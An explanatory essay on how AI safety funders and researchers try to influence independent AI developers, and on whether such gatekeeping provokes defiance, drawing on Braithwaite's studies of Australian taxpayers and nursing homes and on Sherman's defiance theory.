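# Safety gatekeeping and defiance among independent AI developers

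## Independent AI developers and the people who try to influence them

An independent AI developer is a person, volunteer group or small organisation that builds or modifies AI models outside the major laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who fear severe harm from AI often try to influence what these developers build and publish. They give or refuse grants, praise some projects and condemn others, and promote norms about what a responsible developer releases. These are forms of gatekeeping, which means deciding who gets money, standing or approval, and which work or releases count as acceptable. Because gatekeepers can seldom compel anyone, their influence depends largely on whether they win developers over or provoke them into doing what the gatekeepers least want.

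### What independent developers can do

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is beyond any hobbyist's means, but small models are cheap to train. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported, in a note reproduced by Willison (2026), that it took about three hours and $73 to train a model that outscored GPT-2, the language model OpenAI built in 2019. OpenAI's original training run took a week on 32 specialised chips and cost about $43,000. GPT-2 is weak by present standards, but Karpathy estimates that the cost of matching it has fallen about 2.5-fold every year.

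Most independent developers start from somebody else's model, because some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. "Open source" is a stricter term, since the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires detailed information about the training data. Developers can fine-tune an open-weight model by training it a little further on new examples, such as legal documents or text in a minority language. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. Other developers compress models so that they run on a home computer.

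Independent developers account for a substantial share of open-weight model downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models. Companies' models made up about 70% of downloads before 2022 but 37% by 2025, while the share from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, and many are of a company's model repackaged in a more convenient format. Three groups that specialise in this repackaging accounted for over 22% of downloads in the latest year. Downloads are also very unevenly spread. Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, and about half have fewer than 200 downloads each (Hugging Face, 2026). People who want to influence independent developers could ignore most of them, but they can't tell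 in advance which ones will matter.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had sold a company that made PDF software, would have been hard to identify in advance. He built the first version of OpenClaw in about an hour because, he said, he "was annoyed that it didn't exist". OpenClaw is an agent, a program that lets a language model take actions such as managing email or controlling a web browser. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by early February 2026 a record 145,000-plus people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, while experts warned that such agents make too many mistakes and are open to malware. Within weeks Steinberger had joined OpenAI, so a developer may not stay independent for long.

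Independent developers also pool their work. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. One member published a fine-tuned model, WizardVicunaLM, but lacked the means to make larger versions. Other members donated computing power and trained versions with up to 30 billion parameters. Nobody organised this, so a worried outsider would have had no one to ask to stop it.

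### EleutherAI

The best-known group of this kind is EleutherAI. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform. They wanted to make a public copy of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI had just announced but not published. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group had no formal membership, so anyone could join the server and call themselves a member.

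In a history of its first year, EleutherAI called itself a "tinker project for a few bored nerds" who had not expected to get very far. Donors provided the hardware. Leahy still had access to Google's research computing programme from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2, and in January 2021 the group announced that CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, would lend it graphics chips for free. The volunteers assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and then published a series of models. The last, released in early 2022, was GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and was the largest English-language model then available to the public. In 2023 the group incorporated as a non-profit, which made it easier to hold grants and pay staff. EleutherAI now has 15 employees and a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

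From the group's first year, EleutherAI's members named alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, as a central reason for their work. They argued that companies have an incentive to play down the risks of their models, and that outsiders can study those risks only if they have large models of their own. Other people who also worry about the dangers of AI conclude that powerful models should stay unpublished. One of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed in 2023 and 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* feared the misuse of open models more than anything the big companies might do. Independent developers and the people who try to restrain them are therefore overlapping groups, and some of the sharpest disputes about release are between people who agree on how much is at stake.

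### The safety community and its means of influence

The safety community consists of the researchers, funders, campaigners and laboratory staff who work to reduce severe risks from AI. It is small, with perhaps 1,100 people working full-time for its organisations in 2025. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. The community now also includes non-profits such as METR, which tests the most advanced models, and safety researchers inside the companies that build them. Many of these people live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area and know each other socially, but they do not all agree on policy. Among the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, three thought it a mistake to campaign for a pause in AI development and one supported a pause. A report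 that "the safety community" objected to a release may therefore describe the views of only some of its members.

The AI safety field's most tangible means of influence over independent developers is money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups, universities and individual researchers working on the arrival of very powerful AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) A developer may get a salary from this money if their project fits the funder's view of useful work, but will not if it looks reckless. The field also influences developers through public approval and blame. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where much of the field discusses its research, admits as members only those who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that a job in alignment is not enough. Admission therefore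 gives an outsider standing in the field, and not being admitted is a mild snub.

The community also promotes norms about research and release. EleutherAI's members discussed nearly everything in public, but they weighed the release of major models carefully and, as Phang and colleagues explain, relied on shared norms to keep people from spreading hazardous information in conversation. A more specific norm is staged release, which means publishing smaller versions of a model before larger ones to allow time to study misuse. This matters because a company that offers a model only through its website can withdraw it or add safeguards, but nobody can recall open weights once strangers have copied them. Any study or persuasion therefore has to happen before the weights are released.

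The waiting period in a staged release is useful only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. A single outsider with enough computing power can do that, as OpenAI had reason to fear in 2019, when several people tried to copy GPT-2. The falling cost of training makes it easier to copy a model of any given size. So even if the large laboratories accept staged release as a norm, it may still depend on the cooperation of people who never agreed to it.

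### Requests without legal force

The safety community has no legal power over independent developers. It can campaign for laws, but officials enforce them, and the main laws on advanced AI do not cover most independent developers. California enacted one such law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it imposes duties on "frontier developers", meaning those who use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Karpathy's three-hour run on eight chips used roughly 10²⁰ operations, about a millionth of the threshold. Legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

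The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Under the guidelines set out in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that.

A developer can therefore turn down most requests from the safety community with little consequence. Steinberger did rename his agent after a dispute with Anthropic, but a company can go to court over a name, and it has no comparable remedy against a stranger who publishes a model that its safety staff consider unwise. Refusing also does not necessarily cut off support. EleutherAI did its early work on hardware from Google, CoreWeave and other donors outside the safety field. Someone who fine-tunes models at home for amusement loses nothing by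 annoying alignment researchers, but someone who hopes to work with them, as several EleutherAI members did, may lose a career. If gatekeeping works at all, it probably works best on people who already want to join the safety community.

### Defiance, disagreement and law-breaking

Open defiance means knowingly and publicly refusing what the gatekeepers ask. It is usually legal under current law. A developer who publishes a small model has probably broken no rule that a court would enforce, even if every safety researcher objected. People can also break the law without open defiance, for example by violating a model's licence quietly or without having read it.

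It is harder for outsiders to tell defiance from ordinary disagreement. Lee and colleagues read 134 discussions from r/LocalLLaMA, dating from March 2023 to January 2025, and found plenty of hostility to the idea of AI safety. Critics there saw "safety" as a pretext for large companies to get regulators to shut out competitors. Members thought the risk of misuse was small and argued that bad actors would exist whether or not models were available. A person could hold all these opinions and still delay a release when asked. Some members came closer to defiance by suggesting that companies were publishing weights partly to make any future law unenforceable, but this was a theory about the companies' motives, not an account of the members' own actions. The complaints were also mostly about regulators and the content filters in commercial products, so they are only indirect evidence of how developers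 respond to safety researchers.

"Uncensored" models, which are fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests, show how hard it is to infer a developer's attitude from what they publish. These models were popular on the forum with people who wanted to write horror stories or engage in erotic role-play, and who found the commercial filters paternalistic. One developer might make such a model to spite the people who built the filters, and another because users keep asking for it, but the files they publish could be identical. Researchers who study how people respond to tax inspectors and other authorities distinguish these attitudes more finely, using five postures, but an observer would still need to know more than what a person did to tell which posture they hold.

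### What would count as an effect

Judging the effect of gatekeeping means asking whether the same developer would have acted differently if treated differently. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, and it is easy to misread. EleutherAI published models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, one of 6 billion that June, and one of 20 billion early the next year. According to the group's own history, the two smallest models sat in storage for months because the volunteers thought of them as practice and forgot about them, and a worldwide shortage of graphics chips held up work on something larger. Going by the dates alone, a supporter of gatekeeping might mistake this sequence for a successful staged release.

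It is just as easy to overestimate how much outsiders influence developers. Suppose safety researchers condemn a developer, who then publishes the model anyway with an angry post about censorship. The condemnation may have hardened the developer's resolve. But the researchers may have spoken up because the developer was plainly about to publish, in which case the anger changed only the post, not the decision. Grants can likewise appear to make developers more cautious when they don't. Richard Ngo, one of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, said that the field favours people already concerned about AI risk when it hands out jobs and money. If so, its grantees would be more cautious than other developers even if no grant had changed anyone's mind.

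Better evidence would come from a developer who stated a plan before the safety community intervened and afterwards either changed it or kept to it, or from similar developers whom the community treated differently. Such cases are scarce in AI, so the argument draws on research on taxpayers and nursing homes, whose dealings with inspectors are much better documented.

There are three main positions on gatekeeping. The first is that it provokes defiance, because people who feel shut out or lectured by a group with no authority over them become more likely to do what it warned against. The second is that gatekeeping is justified despite the resentment it causes, because delaying or preventing dangerous releases matters more. The third is that developers act for their own reasons, such as curiosity, usefulness, reputation or money, and would do much the same however the safety community treated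 them.

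## How people position themselves towards an authority

Each of the three positions on gatekeeping depends on why people refuse what an authority asks. A person may refuse because the authority has insulted them or because they never cared what it wanted, and an apology can help only with the insult. The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite (2009) describes such differences in detail in *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, based on nursing homes and taxpayers in Australia. She argues that any authority threatens the people under it because it can restrict what they do and judge them for what they have done. People cope by placing themselves nearer to the authority or further from it, and the stance they take is their motivational posture. Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart explain in *Taxation threat, motivational postures, and responsive regulation* that this posture comes with a narrative that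 protects people from the authority's bad opinion.

Braithwaite thinks of postures as things that people know about themselves, discuss with friends and are willing to show, so she measures them by asking people. People may give a flattering account of themselves, which matters less for describing how they present themselves to an authority than for predicting what they will do.

### Nursing homes and their inspectors

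The idea of postures came from a test of a theory that two American political scientists, Robert Kagan and John Scholz, proposed in 1984. In their theory, inspectors hold three images of a company that breaks a rule. An amoral calculator weighs the cost of complying against the chance of getting caught. A political citizen breaks a rule because it considers the rule unreasonable. An incompetent organisation doesn't know what the law requires or can't organise itself to comply. Kagan and Scholz wanted inspectors to police the calculator, to argue with the political citizen while staying ready to change the rule, and to educate the incompetent organisation, because in their view a fine wouldn't teach it how to run itself.

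Braithwaite and her colleagues included questions about the three images in a study of Australian nursing-home regulation and found little sign that inspectors thought in those terms. Inspectors ranked homes on a single scale from bad apples to good apples. They put profit-seekers and incompetents together at the bad end, apparently because they found the two hard to tell apart, and well-meaning objectors at the good end. Their decisions about what to do depended simply on whether a home would fix its problems without pressure.

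The researchers then asked the directors who ran the homes how they saw the inspections and what they thought both sides were trying to achieve. Factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, produced four clusters. These mostly reflected how directors got on with inspectors, and had little to do with profit or competence. Braithwaite suggests that criticism, and people's reactions to it, overshadowed everything else during an inspection. She does not conclude that profit and competence were unimportant.

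She named the four clusters commitment, capitulation, resistance and disengagement. A committed director agrees with the goals of the rules and builds them into how the home is run. A capitulating director obeys the inspectors to avoid trouble, without thinking much about the rules' purpose. A resistant director sees the inspectors as oppressive and unforgiving, and objects to how they use their power. A disengaged director has stopped caring what the inspectors think.

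Braithwaite reports five findings about how these postures related to inspections:

1. Commitment and capitulation tended to go with meeting the standards, and resistance and disengagement with falling short.
2. Inspectors were more likely to decide that a home needed outside intervention if its managers were resistant or disengaged.
3. Resistant and disengaged managers were more likely to see the inspectors as coercive and intrusive.
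4. Resistance went with improving compliance where the home saw its inspectors as cooperative and the inspectors had judged intervention unnecessary.
5. Disengagement went with worsening compliance whatever the inspectors did.

If resistance depends on how people are treated, a safety researcher who gets an angry reply from an independent developer may still be able to influence them. Silence may be the worse sign, because the disengaged homes declined. But the finding about resistance is open to doubt, since the inspectors chose which homes to leave alone and presumably chose the ones they expected to improve. Some of those homes might have improved under any inspector. The disengaged homes may also have declined for another reason, as a director who has given up on the inspectors may have given up on the home as well.

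The researchers also asked whether directors kept their distance because of how the inspectors treated them or because they disagreed with the inspectors' aims. Both mattered, but not equally for every director. Resistant directors felt shut out of consultations, believed that the inspectors distrusted them, disputed their results and doubted their competence, but did not disagree with the broader aim of providing care. Disengaged directors rejected both the inspectors' legitimacy and shared aims, including professional standards in nursing. Capitulating directors got on well with the inspectors but would abandon them if provoked, because they were only weakly committed to the goals.

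On this account, disputes over model release between people who agree about the dangers of AI look more like resistance than disengagement. A developer in such a dispute would have reason to keep talking to the safety community, even if the last conversation went very badly.

### Five postures among taxpayers

When Braithwaite moved on to tax, she added a fifth posture, game playing, in which people treat the rules as a contest and try to win by finding gaps. Tax law is well suited to this because it is complicated and sometimes unclear, and professionals can point out where. Game players pay close attention to the law's wording but little to its purpose, while the disengaged would rather not think about the law at all. Braithwaite mentions an Australian barrister who appeared in court in 2001 after filing no income tax return for 40 years. He reportedly said that he had kept "as far away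 from the Income Tax Act as possible" in his thoughts, whereas a game player would have studied it.

Game playing is possible only when a rule has definite wording. An independent developer could keep a training run just under a legal threshold like California's, but can't find a loophole in a vague request to be careful.

Most of Braithwaite's evidence on taxpayers comes from a survey that the Centre for Tax System Integrity at the Australian National University began in 2000, the year Australia introduced a goods-and-services tax. The Australian Taxation Office helped fund the research. The researchers wrote to 7,754 people drawn at random from the electoral rolls, and 2,040 returned completed questionnaires. This was 29 per cent of the sample, excluding people who had moved or were too ill to answer. That response rate is low, but tax surveys seldom get a much higher one. Respondents rated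 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the ratings for each posture.

| Posture | One of the statements, paraphrased | Mean score | Share scoring above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | I feel morally obliged to pay my tax | 3.85 | 92% |
| Capitulation | It is best to cooperate with the tax office, however cooperative it is | 3.40 | 73% |
| Resistance | It matters not to let the tax office push you around | 3.18 | 55% |
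| Game playing | I like the game of finding grey areas in tax law | 2.42 | 13% |
| Disengagement | I don't care if I do the wrong thing by the tax office | 2.31 | 7% |

One person can hold several postures at once. Since 92 per cent of respondents scored above the midpoint on commitment and 55 per cent on resistance, at least 47 per cent must have scored above it on both. Braithwaite regards this as healthy, because people in a democracy can support a tax and still complain about the officials who collect it. *Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Tan and Braithwaite, 2018) likewise found that small-business taxpayers in New Zealand could hold more than one posture, and that they cooperated with or defied the tax authority depending on the circumstances. A single angry post or friendly email from a developer is therefore poor evidence of a settled attitude.

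The survey measures commitment more reliably than the other four postures. Answers to the commitment statements were fairly consistent with each other, with a reliability coefficient of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect consistency. The other four scales scored between 0.63 and 0.69, so they give only a rough idea of where an individual stands and are more useful for comparing groups.

Braithwaite found that people's postures were more stable than she had expected. She had thought they would shift as the tax office's behaviour changed, but individuals' scores in 2000 correlated with their scores five years later at between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the posture. She suggests this is partly because most Australians have little contact with the tax office beyond an annual return, so little happens to change their minds, and partly because postures are rooted in people's values. People who wanted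 wealth, standing and influence tended to score higher on resistance and especially on game playing, while the disengaged cared less than others about ideals of almost any kind.

This stability somewhat supports the view that developers act for their own reasons. If a developer's stance depends on what they want from life, a single grant or insult is unlikely to change it much.

The averages moved a little between 2000 and 2005. Among the 583 people whose answers the researchers could match across those years, commitment fell from 3.90 to 3.76 and resistance rose from 3.16 to 3.21. Disengagement and game playing both fell by 0.07. After 2002 the tax office had shifted from explaining the new tax to enforcing it. Perhaps enforcement annoyed people who took the tax office seriously and discouraged those who didn't. But the changes are small, there was no comparison group, and other events in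 Australia over those five years could have caused them.

### Resistant and dismissive defiance

The five postures cannot be ranked on a single scale of distance from an authority. When Braithwaite analysed people's scores on all five, she found two separate dimensions, which together accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. The first is roughly how much people like the authority, with commitment and capitulation at one end and resistance at the other. The second is how far they defer to it, and people low in deference score high on game playing and disengagement.

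Game playing was almost unrelated to liking. Game players were very slightly more likely than other people to say the tax office did its job well (a correlation of 0.08), whereas resistant people were much less likely to say so (−0.44). Disengaged people tended to score low on both liking and deference.

Braithwaite builds her theory of defiance on these two dimensions. Resistant defiance is an attempt to change how an authority behaves. Resisters accept that there should be a tax office, and would have less reason to resist one that was reasonable and fair. They want a hearing, and may accept losing the argument if the process is fair. Dismissive people deny that the authority has any right to set limits, and express this through disengagement and game playing. They are not seeking a hearing, and their conflict with the authority can end only when the two sides settle which freedoms the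 person must give up and which the authority must leave alone.

People can slip from one kind of defiance into the other. Braithwaite's example is a television interview with a Muslim cleric in November 2005, after Australian police had raided homes under new anti-terrorism laws. The cleric first criticised the raids and said he had never broken an Australian law. When the interviewer pressed him on what might drive young men to violence, he answered that injustice was a sickness that could destroy a society. Braithwaite sees his complaint shifting from one law to the whole system of government. The example is weak because the interviewer was asking about other people's motives and, as Braithwaite acknowledges, the cleric was presumably not describing his own view. But it does show how an interviewer can push someone with a specific complaint into defending a much broader one.

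The safety community is probably at greater risk of being dismissed than a tax office is. Most Australians accept that somebody has to collect taxes, and few of Braithwaite's respondents were dismissive. Safety researchers can't count on that kind of acceptance. People can claim authority without having it in law, as Braithwaite illustrates with the self-appointed "regulators" in Warren G's 1994 rap song "Regulate". But they have to persuade others to accept that authority before they can complain of disobedience.

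Someone who rejects an authority may also need another one to turn to. Braithwaite suggests that game-playing taxpayers turn to lawyers and accountants, because they know the law and their standing rivals the tax office's. An independent developer who rejects the safety community can look to other developers for advice and approval. A forum such as r/LocalLLaMA might provide both, though nobody has measured its members' postures.

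### How people come to defy

To find out what leads to each kind of defiance, Braithwaite surveyed the same people again in 2001–02 and 2005. She fitted structural equation models, which are sets of linked regressions in which one variable can affect another directly or through other variables. The models link people's outlook and ways of coping with tax in 2000 to their defiance in 2005, with their opinions of the tax office's integrity, measured at the second survey, as an intermediate variable.

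People who were disillusioned with Australian democracy, believing for example that the rich had far better access to the law, were more likely to feel oppressed by tax. Those who felt oppressed tended to rate the tax office lower for integrity later on, and both the feeling and the low ratings predicted more resistance in 2005. People who saw tax as a moral duty tended to resist less, partly because they tended to want an honest adviser who took no risks. The whole model accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in resistance.

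Other things being equal, disillusioned people were more likely to want an honest adviser and less likely to want an aggressive one who could find inventive ways to cut their tax, so they were not looking for a way to cheat. Their grievance resembles the suspicion on r/LocalLLaMA that "safety" serves the large companies. If the resemblance is more than superficial, a gatekeeper would respond best by showing that it was not acting for those companies.

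People who placed a high value on wealth, standing and influence were more likely to feel oppressed by tax. That feeling led to dismissiveness, both directly and by making an aggressive adviser more attractive. Moral duty again reduced dismissiveness. This model accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in dismissiveness. Braithwaite found little sign of a political programme behind it. Support for small government mattered less than a personal wish to get ahead, and the tax office seems mostly to have been an obstacle to that wish.

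In an earlier chapter of the book, on integrity and trust, Braithwaite's models accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in resistance but only 8 per cent of the variation in dismissiveness. In another, on whose example people follow, models with measures such as competitiveness, cynicism about the law and choice of adviser accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in resistance and 53 per cent in dismissiveness. A tax office that became visibly more honest and trustworthy might therefore win over many of its resisters but hardly any of the people who dismissed it. If developers are at all like taxpayers, politer gatekeeping would also win over mainly the resisters.

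These percentages probably overstate the support for the theory. Respondents described their ideal adviser and their posture in the same 2005 questionnaire, so an aggressive adviser might encourage dismissiveness or might appeal to people who are already dismissive. The questions also overlap. People who enjoy looking for grey areas in tax law will naturally like the idea of a creative accountant, and those who doubt the tax office's integrity will naturally agree with complaints about it. Ordering surveys by time rules out some explanations but doesn't establish cause, because a person's temperament or a bad year in business could affect several of these answers at once.

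Perceived deterrence, meaning the belief that tax cheats run a real risk, had mixed effects. It was associated with feeling more oppressed, which increases both kinds of defiance, but it also directly lowered dismissiveness. Over time, it was also associated with higher opinions of the tax office's integrity, perhaps because honest taxpayers like to know that someone is catching the cheats. A later article, *Deterrence, Coping Styles and Defiance* (Braithwaite and Reinhart, 2013), argues that deterrence can raise or undermine compliance depending on how people cope with the threat. People become resistant when feeling oppressed outweighs thinking morally, and dismissive when they are also determined to take control of their own tax bill. The article also reports that, overall, people who perceived more deterrence went on to evade less tax.

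The safety community might not get the same benefit. A tax office can audit and fine people, so it restrains them even as it causes resentment. Gatekeepers without such powers may cause some of the same resentment while restraining people much less.

### Which kind of defiance predicts law-breaking

An authority can tolerate considerable hostility if people still do what it asks. To see whether they did, the researchers asked 11 questions in each survey about undeclared income, exaggerated deductions and cash work hidden from the tax office. They counted anyone who admitted to any of these as an evader. Among people who took part throughout, 27 per cent were evaders in 2000, 26 per cent in 2002 and 29 per cent in 2005. This measure groups trivial offenders with serious ones, but Braithwaite preferred it to counting admissions because a person with one very effective way of evading tax doesn't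 need the others.

She then tested whether defiance at one date predicted evasion at a later one, after allowing for whether the person was already evading. She used logistic regression, in which a coefficient of *b* means the odds of the outcome are multiplied by *e* to the power *b* when that predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

| Period | Dismissiveness: coefficient | Dismissiveness: odds multiplied by | Resistance: coefficient |
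|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2002 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| 2002 to 2005 | 0.69 | 2.0 | −0.29 |
| 2000 to 2005 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.42 |

All three coefficients for dismissiveness are statistically significant, but none of those for resistance are. For someone with a 20 per cent chance of evading (odds of one to four), an extra point of dismissiveness would raise that chance to about 46 per cent in the first period and about 33 per cent in the other two. A full point is a big difference, though, because most people's scores on the underlying scales were within about 0.6 of the average. Half a point would multiply the odds by roughly 1.8 in the first period and 1.4 in the others.

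The angry taxpayers, who probably took up more of the tax office's time, were not measurably more likely than others to start cheating. This is Braithwaite's most useful result for gatekeepers, because it suggests that the loudest critics may not be the people to worry about. The evidence is stronger for the two shorter periods than for the five-year one, where the estimates for the two kinds of defiance (0.67 and 0.42) are fairly close and the data do not rule out a real effect of resistance.

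Past behaviour was also a better guide to evasion than dismissiveness. People who had evaded before had about five to nine times the odds of evading later. With all the variables included, the regressions classified 75 to 80 per cent of people correctly. This was only slightly better than guessing that nobody would evade, which would have been right for over 70 per cent of people. A gatekeeper who tried to identify future rule-breakers from their attitudes would make many mistakes.

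Some of the link between dismissiveness and evasion may come from how the researchers measured them. The game-playing statements include one about enjoying the challenge of minimising tax, so the dismissiveness scale partly measures an interest in paying less, whereas the resistance statements are mostly about the tax office's conduct. All the evidence of evasion is also self-reported. People who don't care what the tax office thinks may be more willing to admit evasion to a researcher, in which case dismissiveness would predict candour as well as cheating. Controlling for earlier admissions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

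Only 511 people answered all three surveys, about one in fifteen of those the researchers first approached. To check for bias, Braithwaite compared them with 260 people who had ignored the first two surveys and answered a short version of the third. Those who answered all three were older and better educated, and they scored lower on resistance. They scored higher on commitment and also on disengagement, which is surprising because one would expect disengaged people to ignore the surveys. The differences were small, but the check doesn't cover people who never replied.

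All of this evidence comes from one country during one tax reform. Other researchers have since applied the postures elsewhere. For example, *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice* (Murphy, 2016) studied tax offenders and people who had recently dealt with the police. But police officers and tax inspectors have legal authority that safety researchers lack, so the evasion result doesn't show how often dismissive developers publish things that the safety community considers dangerous. It does give a reason to expect them to do so more often than resistant developers.

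People who defy an authority may still care about other people. In 2005 the researchers asked respondents to write down what they owed the government and what they owed their fellow Australians. Braithwaite compared answers from people at the extremes of each scale, choosing six from each group. The most dismissive wrote that their duties to the government were things like obeying the law and keeping out of trouble, and one proposed to vote it out. They were more generous towards other Australians, and wrote of doing the right thing, not making anyone else's life harder and helping to maintain a decent standard of living for all. Braithwaite concludes that officials are wrong to see defiant people as entirely selfish. She picked the answers for how meaningful they were, so they can't show how common such feelings are. But a developer who dismisses the safety community may, like these taxpayers,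 still care about not hurting people.

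## The case that gatekeeping provokes defiance

The first position on gatekeeping rests on the worry that developers who care about other people may still publish a dangerous model if they have come to see caution as the demand of a hostile group. This worry could be justified even if only one developer reacted this way, provided that developer had a sufficiently dangerous model, because nobody can recall open weights.

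### What each posture would look like

Valerie Braithwaite's five postures translate fairly easily into things that developers do, although the same conduct usually has other possible explanations.

| Posture | What a developer might do | Another reason for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Test a model for misuse and hold it back if the results are bad | A customer insists on the tests |
| Capitulation | Paste a standard safety statement into the model's description | The hosting site's form asks for one |
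| Resistance | Argue in public that staged release is a mistake | Plain disagreement, with no grievance |
| Disengagement | Publish without reading or answering safety researchers | The developer has never heard of them |
| Game playing | Stop a training run just under a legal threshold | The money ran out at that point |

Some developers might also release a model to provoke. Braithwaite writes that dismissive defiance can be passive, when people ignore attempts to control them, or active, when they challenge the authority and try to take control back. A developer who advertised a model for answering the questions safety researchers most wanted it to refuse would be actively defiant. Like a game player, this developer would need somebody to have set a limit, but would want to be seen breaking it.

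Developers may stay just under a threshold without any ill feeling. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that as legal duties grow heavier, developers and firms try to "minimise formal exposure rather than substantive impact", for instance by moving work to another jurisdiction or leaving the risk to whoever uses the model next. On this account, they are adapting sensibly to competition and limited resources, and would do so even under a regulator they liked.

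### From a refusal to a provocation

Suppose a programmer asks a safety funder for money to build a tool and gets a two-line rejection, while a friend of the grant-makers gets a grant. The programmer decides the process was unfair, stops showing plans to safety researchers, and spends more time on a forum whose members admire uncensored models. A year later the programmer releases an uncensored model, partly to please the forum and partly to annoy the funder. The safety community can no longer discourage this by withholding money or approval, because the programmer has stopped seeking either.

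The early steps resemble what happened in Australian nursing homes, where resistant directors felt shut out and distrusted. Braithwaite's account of why an audience matters applies to the later steps. She writes that people who defy an authority in public are "inventing an identity that is attractive to ourselves and to others". They present their defiance as courage or foresight and appeal to values their audience shares, so a developer whom one community calls reckless can be a hero in another.

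Braithwaite also draws on the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who in 1957 described how people fend off blame by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, blaming the victim, condemning their critics or appealing to a higher loyalty. Some AI developers argue in similar ways. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) is a study of an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. The software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke sums up the justifications the researchers heard as four arguments: users should be free to run software for any purpose, openness is good in itself, technology is just a hammer, and somebody would have built it anyway. Developers who compare technology to a hammer are denying responsibility, and those who invoke users' freedom are appealing to a higher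 loyalty. But a developer can hold these views sincerely before anyone has complained, and calling them excuses assumes that the developer has done something wrong.

The chain could also break at any point. If each of its four steps (feeling wronged, drawing away, finding another audience and releasing something to provoke) followed from the one before half the time, one refusal in 16 would end in a provocation. These figures are invented, but they show why both sides can find the story plausible. Any one applicant would be unlikely to respond this way, but a funder that turned down 200 people would cause about a dozen provocations. Most of these would probably be harmless, since few applicants can build anything dangerous.

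The alignment researcher Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, went through the early steps in 2026. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes how Resolution, a research organisation, offered him a job and then withdrew it because it feared his public political opinions would put off other recruits. Ngo replied that he would be no less vocal and could not in good conscience recommend working there. He also gave Resolution credit for making the offer at all, and acknowledged that his existing doubts about the alignment community had influenced his verdict. Like a resister, he complained openly about how an organisation had used its power, but he went no further.

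### Sherman's theory of when sanctions backfire

In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993), the criminologist Lawrence Sherman tried to explain why the same punishment leads some people to offend less and others to offend more, and has no effect on the rest. He defined defiance as a net increase in offending caused by "a proud, shameless reaction" to a sanction. His definition is narrower than Valerie Braithwaite's. It excludes a developer who writes a furious post but changes no plans.

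Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, set out the four conditions that Sherman considered necessary:

1. The offender sees the sanction as unfair.
2. The offender has weak bonds to the people imposing it or to the community they represent.
3. The offender feels that the sanction stigmatises, meaning that it condemns the person and not just the act.
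4. The offender refuses to acknowledge the shame that it causes.

Shame drives the process. People who admit to feeling it can recognise the harm they did and try not to repeat it, but those who refuse to admit it may get angry instead, because anger protects them from what feels like an attack. The two sides can then keep trading insults and humiliations. Sherman's theory predicts different reactions to an unfair sanction depending on the person's bonds and how they respond to shame.

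| | Accepts the shame | Refuses the shame |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong bonds** | Offends less | No effect |
| **Weak bonds** | No effect, or possibly offends less | Offends more |

Bouffard and Piquero note that sanctions, broadly understood, can be social or moral as well as legal, so public condemnation by safety researchers would count as one. Sherman also thought that his principles applied to groups, which would include a volunteer collective. Most independent developers have no ties to the safety community, which puts them in the bottom row of the table. If they think the condemnation is unfair, it will restrain them only if they feel ashamed in front of people whose opinion means little to them. A developer who works with alignment researchers and hopes to continue is in the top row, where the worst outcome Sherman predicts is no effect. The same angry thread could therefore restrain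 a developer with ties to the researchers who wrote it and provoke one without them, and the researchers would mostly hear from the developer they knew.

This is the best theoretical support for the claim that gatekeeping provokes defiance. It implies that critics should criticize the release rather than the developer's character. A developer who is told "this model explains how to do the following dangerous thing" has something to fix, but one who is told "only a reckless person would publish this" does not.

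However, Sherman warned that a sanction may make the wider community more compliant even if it makes the person punished less so. If a hundred developers watch the safety community condemn another developer, some of them may take more care even as the target becomes more stubborn. Their caution would be harder to see than the target's reaction. Sherman also admitted that the theory went beyond the evidence he had, and the researchers who have since tested it studied offenders and the police.

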